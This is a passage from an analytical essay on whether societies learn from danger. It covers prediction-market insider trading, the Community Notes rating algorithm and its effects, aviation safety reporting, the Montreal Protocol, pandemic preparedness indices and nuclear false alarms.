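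The prices also reflect the knowledge of a small minority of traders rather than the wisdom of a crowd in the usual sense. Gómez-Cram and colleagues compared each Polymarket account's record with what it would have been if the direction of its trades had been random. They concluded that about 3% of accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Some of these traders do real research, such as a French trader who paid for private polls before the 2024 election and won about $85 million. Others may have already known the answer. The same analysis identified 1,950 accounts as possible traders on non-public information.

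Hours before Iran's missile attack on Israel in October 2024, six new accounts bought prediction-market contracts on the attack for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026)). In April 2026, American prosecutors brought their first case of this kind, charging a soldier with using classified information to win about $410,000 by betting on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Israeli prosecutors have charged a reservist and a civilian over bets on the timing of strikes on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*.

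Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, reports that the economist Robin Hanson, who developed much of the theory of these markets, thinks inside information is the point of them. Hanson is right if the only aim is an accurate price, but when a soldier bets on a secret raid, the enemy learns from the price that a raid is coming, while the Pentagon learns nothing new. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders* found that large traders and bots copied the positions of suspected insiders before strikes on Iran, which makes the signal easier to see. In October 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned troops from betting on non-public information and warned that "our enemies watch movements in these markets" (Toropin (2026), in *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*).

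People can also cheat by faking trades or influencing the result. Traders who buy from and sell to themselves make a market look busier than it is. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* put the typical share of such trades at about 1%, with a maximum of 22%, but its method misses rings of several accounts. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University looked for such rings in 2025 and flagged about a quarter of Polymarket's volume as suspicious. Influencing the result is more worrying. A journalist who had received death threats said he feared that bettors would press reporters to change their stories (WNYC's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics*).

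Researchers can score a market price without random assignment by comparing it with other forecasts of the same event. On that evidence, heavily traded markets pass the gain test, at least against polling models in one election. The thinly traded House markets are evidence against transfer. A military intelligence bulletin has urged analysts to include Polymarket data in threat assessments, according to The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence*, but this doesn't show that they do. The best-documented effect on policy so far is Hegseth's ban.

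### Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and those rated well enough appear under the post for everyone. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta started using a version of it in the United States in 2025, when it dropped professional fact-checkers there.

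A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as misleading. Community Notes instead tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one side. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm models each rating as

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive when they match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, by finding the values that best fit all the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right.

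Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and that their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters from one camp and ten from the other judge two notes:

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |

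More raters support the partisan note, but the algorithm attributes most of that support to viewpoint. In the version that Twitter's researchers published, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.4, so only the bridging note would appear. The real calculation also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so when either could explain the ratings, the algorithm favours viewpoint as the explanation.

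X's Community Notes system measures agreement between people who usually disagree, which isn't the same as truth. It could show a false note that both camps believe, and it will withhold a true one that either camp strongly dislikes. The notes that appear seem to be accurate. In a 2024 study, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Missing notes are the bigger problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X wasn't showing those notes to all users on 74% of the posts.

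Notes change what people share. In a survey experiment by Twitter's researchers, people randomly assigned to see notes on misleading posts were less likely to agree with the posts' claims. On the live site, Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted blend of similar posts that didn't, chosen to match its spread up to that moment. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared. Because the drop was sudden and began when the note appeared, it is fairly good evidence that the note was the cause, unless something else tended to happen at the same time, such as a news report debunking the post.

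Notes prevented 46% of the reposts that would have come after they appeared, but only 11% or 12% of reposts over a post's whole life, so about three-quarters of a typical post's spread must happen before the note appears. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) compared engagement with misleading posts before and after the system's wider launch and found no clear reduction, which they also blamed on the delay. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of notes remained unpublished.

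Community Notes passes the gain test. It also does better on use than the government platforms, because people see the note when deciding whether to share a post, and authors are more likely to delete a post once it has one. Nobody has shown that notes make readers better at spotting false posts that don't have one, or that notes have improved elections or public health.

In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, with people still rating them. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran one such system for three months, and it wrote about 1,600 notes. Raters with different political viewpoints scored the AI notes higher than notes people wrote on the same posts. This is an impressive result for AI drafting, but raters may reward a fair-minded tone as readily as a correct fact, and the study did not measure whether readers ended up better informed.

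Adding notes sooner could matter more than writing better ones. If only half of a post's reposts came before its note, instead of three-quarters, the same 46% cut in later reposts would remove 23% of all reposts, about twice as many as now. But AI speeds up only the writing. Enough people from different camps still have to rate each note before it appears, and they will have less time for each one if AI systems submit thousands more.

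## Cases in which societies learned from danger

No trial of forecasting, deliberation or AI advice has lasted long enough, or reached enough people, to show that a society became safer. History can offer such evidence, but people choose examples after they know how things turned out, so famous successes get more attention than failed efforts. Nobody can rerun the past without a particular treaty or safety rule to see what would have happened. Some cases partly avoid these problems because someone set a target in advance, many countries faced the same danger, or scientists can calculate what would have happened otherwise.

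### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any dangerous activity. These worldwide figures are from research co-written by Arnold Barnett of MIT, which MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* summarises:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 |
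| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 |

Allowing for the last period being only five years long, the risk has roughly halved every decade, which is steady improvement rather than clear acceleration. But safety has improved faster than flying has grown. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that departures rose by 22% between the last two decades while fatal accidents fell by about half. Sagan and Ord hope for the same pattern on a larger scale, with total danger falling even as dangerous activity increases.

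A crash in 1974 shows how the aviation industry learns. On 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn everyone else's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

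The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, it received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union explained that pilots would not confess mistakes to the body that could punish them. So NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

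NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. By comparison, Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents among the world's large commercial jets in the decade to 2025. The people involved in a near miss also survive to explain what went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, is independent too. It has been separate from the transport department since 1975, so when it criticises the regulator's rules, it isn't criticising its own. It can only make recommendations, but the FAA can make them binding. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1981 it banned unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at low altitude. NASA says its reports contributed to that rule, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

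In 1998 the Clinton administration set out to cut the fatal accident rate in aviation by 80% by 2007. Because the target was set in advance, it helps with the problem of choosing successes afterwards. *Improving Air Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised the programme for concentrating on past accidents instead of also anticipating new ones. Even so, Barnett (2019) calculates that a passenger's risk of death per flight on US airlines fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15. Some of that fall was probably a return to normal, because two crashes in 1996 alone killed 340 people, but a twentyfold improvement is hard to explain by one bad year.

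### Wiser people or better machines

Better aircraft account for part of this record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. In the decade to 2025, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, and the fourth, whose computers stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits, had 0.04. (Neither figure includes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause was still undetermined. One more accident would hardly change the fourth generation's rate.)

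Fourth-generation jets made 59% of flights in 2025. At the rates above, switching from a fleet made up entirely of third-generation jets to the present mix would cut fatal accidents by about 42%:

0.41 × 0.14 + 0.59 × 0.04 ≈ 0.08

Boeing reports a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades. The 42% attributed to newer aircraft may be too high, since rich airlines with strict regulators tend to fly the newest jets. The remainder could come from better flying, but also from the retirement of even older jets. Airbus, which made most of the fourth-generation jets, has an interest in the comparison.

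Differences between countries suggest that air safety depends on more than the aircraft. Airlines around the world buy jets from the same few manufacturers, yet in 2018–22 passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Poorer countries also have older aircraft and worse airports, so this gap doesn't measure learning alone.

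Studies that follow airlines over time provide more direct evidence. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents. *Learning From Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan) found that specialist airlines learned more when their past errors had varied causes, which made it harder to blame the pilot and look no further.

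Better machines often preserve what people have learned from accidents. In aircraft that carry them, ground-warning devices have almost eliminated crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013). A pilot can forget a safety course, as the Georgia drivers apparently did within two years, but the device still works after everyone who remembers TWA 514 has retired. Building lessons into equipment may make a civilization wiser more reliably than trying to improve each person's judgment.

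### Warnings that nobody used

Madsen and colleagues also found that airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Failing to learn from such near misses can be deadly, as it was on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The FAA had the data to see the risk before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times since 2018, and within 500 feet 348 times. A helicopter at the highest altitude recommended for its route could pass only about 75 feet below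 a landing airliner. FAA rules required a yearly review of the routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had carried it out. Local controllers had also raised concerns. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts about six weeks after the crash.

Each safe landing had probably made the arrangement look safer. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. So a reporting system passes the use test only if someone has the job of looking for patterns in the reports and the power to act on them.

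Aviation as a whole passes the tests of persistence and use, and it comes closer than any other case here to passing the outcome test. It is more doubtful that its methods transfer to other fields. Hospitals have copied aviation's reporting systems, but in 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Pilots have a stronger reason than hospital staff to learn from one another's mistakes, because a similar mistake could kill them.

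### The ozone layer

The aviation industry learned from thousands of small failures, but people had no such chance to practice protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected serious damage.

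Governments acted partly on foresight, but also after an alarming surprise. The theory predicted gradual thinning worldwide, so scientists were surprised when the British Antarctic Survey announced in 1985 that about a third of the ozone over its station was disappearing each spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, long before the worst harm and just before scientists published the measurements that firmly tied this loss to CFCs.

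The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Its members agreed to regular scientific reviews and tightened the limits as the evidence got worse, eventually requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their levels before the ozone hole. The official 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

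A single year is weak evidence of how well the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). Unfavourable weather then made the 2026 hole worse, but NOAA (2026) still considers the long-term recovery on track.

This case also has the best substitute for a second history, because scientists can simulate the chemistry of one. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. They assumed that production would keep growing even as skin cancers and crop damage increased, so the simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's benefit. Even a much smaller benefit would pass the outcome test.

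The treaty's members also keep finding mistakes. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up to make other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

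Governments had unusual advantages in phasing out CFCs. A few companies made most of the world's supply and could also sell the substitutes. The largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Countries that joined the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. When governments tried a similar approach to greenhouse gases in the 1990s, they faced millions of emitters and no easy replacement for fossil fuels, and emissions kept rising. The same governments, with much the same scientists advising them, did well on CFCs and badly on greenhouse gases, which is evidence against treating wisdom as something a civilization either has or lacks.

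### The countries that were best prepared for a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped produce, appeared in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

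By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, or about 2,500 per million people. New Zealand had reported about 50, or ten per million. New Zealand had closed its borders, but the Global Health Security Index gave countries credit for not having banned travellers in earlier outbreaks. Early studies found problems with the index across more countries. In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that it did not predict how well rich countries were responding. Tom Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths.

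Reported deaths are a poor measure of how well a country did, however. Suppose that COVID-19 kills 3% of infected people over 60 and 0.05% of everyone else, and that two countries handle it equally well, with the same share of every age group infected. In the richer country, a quarter of the people are over 60 and officials record 90% of the deaths. In the poorer one, 5% are over 60 and officials record 30%. The recorded deaths per infection are then

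Richer country: (0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 0.05%) × 0.9 ≈ 0.71%

Poorer country: (0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.05%) × 0.3 ≈ 0.06%

The richer country, which would probably also rank higher on the index, appears to have done twelve times worse.

In 2023 Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States did much worse than its score suggested. Nuzzo had helped create the index, which is a reason for some caution, but the adjustments are clearly right in principle. The link may still come from wealth rather than preparation.

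Another large study, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, also adjusted for age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. The United States had scored poorly on the index for public confidence in government and access to health care, but its strong scores elsewhere outweighed these weaknesses in the total. A country with excellent laboratories but a population that ignores health advice may need to be judged by its weakest capacity rather than its average.

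Some countries had rehearsed for a pandemic and still failed to learn. In 2016 Britain simulated a flu pandemic and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. The official inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had not used many of the lessons from its exercises. South Korea had a real outbreak in 2015 of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19. It killed 38 people and embarrassed the government, which then made it legal to approve tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 South Korea was testing on a large scale within weeks. Its officials had learned from a real failure that was small enough to survive, much as new drivers learn from staged experience. A rehearsal on paper seems to teach less, perhaps because nobody has to answer for the result.

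Pandemic preparedness therefore passes the outcome test weakly at best. Its record also suggests that counting plans and institutions is an unreliable way to measure a civilization's wisdom.

### Nuclear near misses

Societies cannot learn to prevent a nuclear war by first going through a smaller one, the way South Korea's MERS outbreak in 2015 taught it to prepare for COVID-19. The world has instead had a series of false alarms and accidents, and people disagree about whether surviving them showed wisdom or luck.

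On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles, and discovered that a training program was running on the live system. The air force later built a separate site for such tests. This looks like wisdom, since the procedure called for checking the warning against independent evidence, and other officers would probably have done the same.

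The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is less reassuring, because the wise decision made that night depended partly on luck in who was on duty. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. But Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and he believed that a colleague with purely military training might have passed on the warning.

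By one account, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to use a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Other accounts suggest the danger was smaller.

A run of years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was low. Oster and colleagues quote a similar point about aviation, that when nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the safety measures worked or people were lucky.

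How people interpret a near miss also affects what they do next. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen went on to make riskier decisions. A leader who remembers the Cuban missile crisis as proof that firmness works may push harder in the next crisis than one who remembers how close it came to nuclear war.

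Governments have learned some things from these scares. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their ships in 1972. But governments lack most of what helped aviation. Serious incidents are rare, and governments keep them secret. The Soviet Union hid Petrov's story until the state collapsed, so no other country could learn from it before then. Even when a government shares a warning, it can fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they realised the rocket was harmless.

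Societies may not survive the final mistake in a nuclear crisis, but they can survive false alarms, lost messages and faulty computers, which are far more common than wars. Nuclear states could exchange records of old incidents without revealing much about their present forces. They would still need a neutral body, similar to NASA in aviation, to which officers on both sides could admit mistakes without being punished by their own government or giving the other side an advantage.
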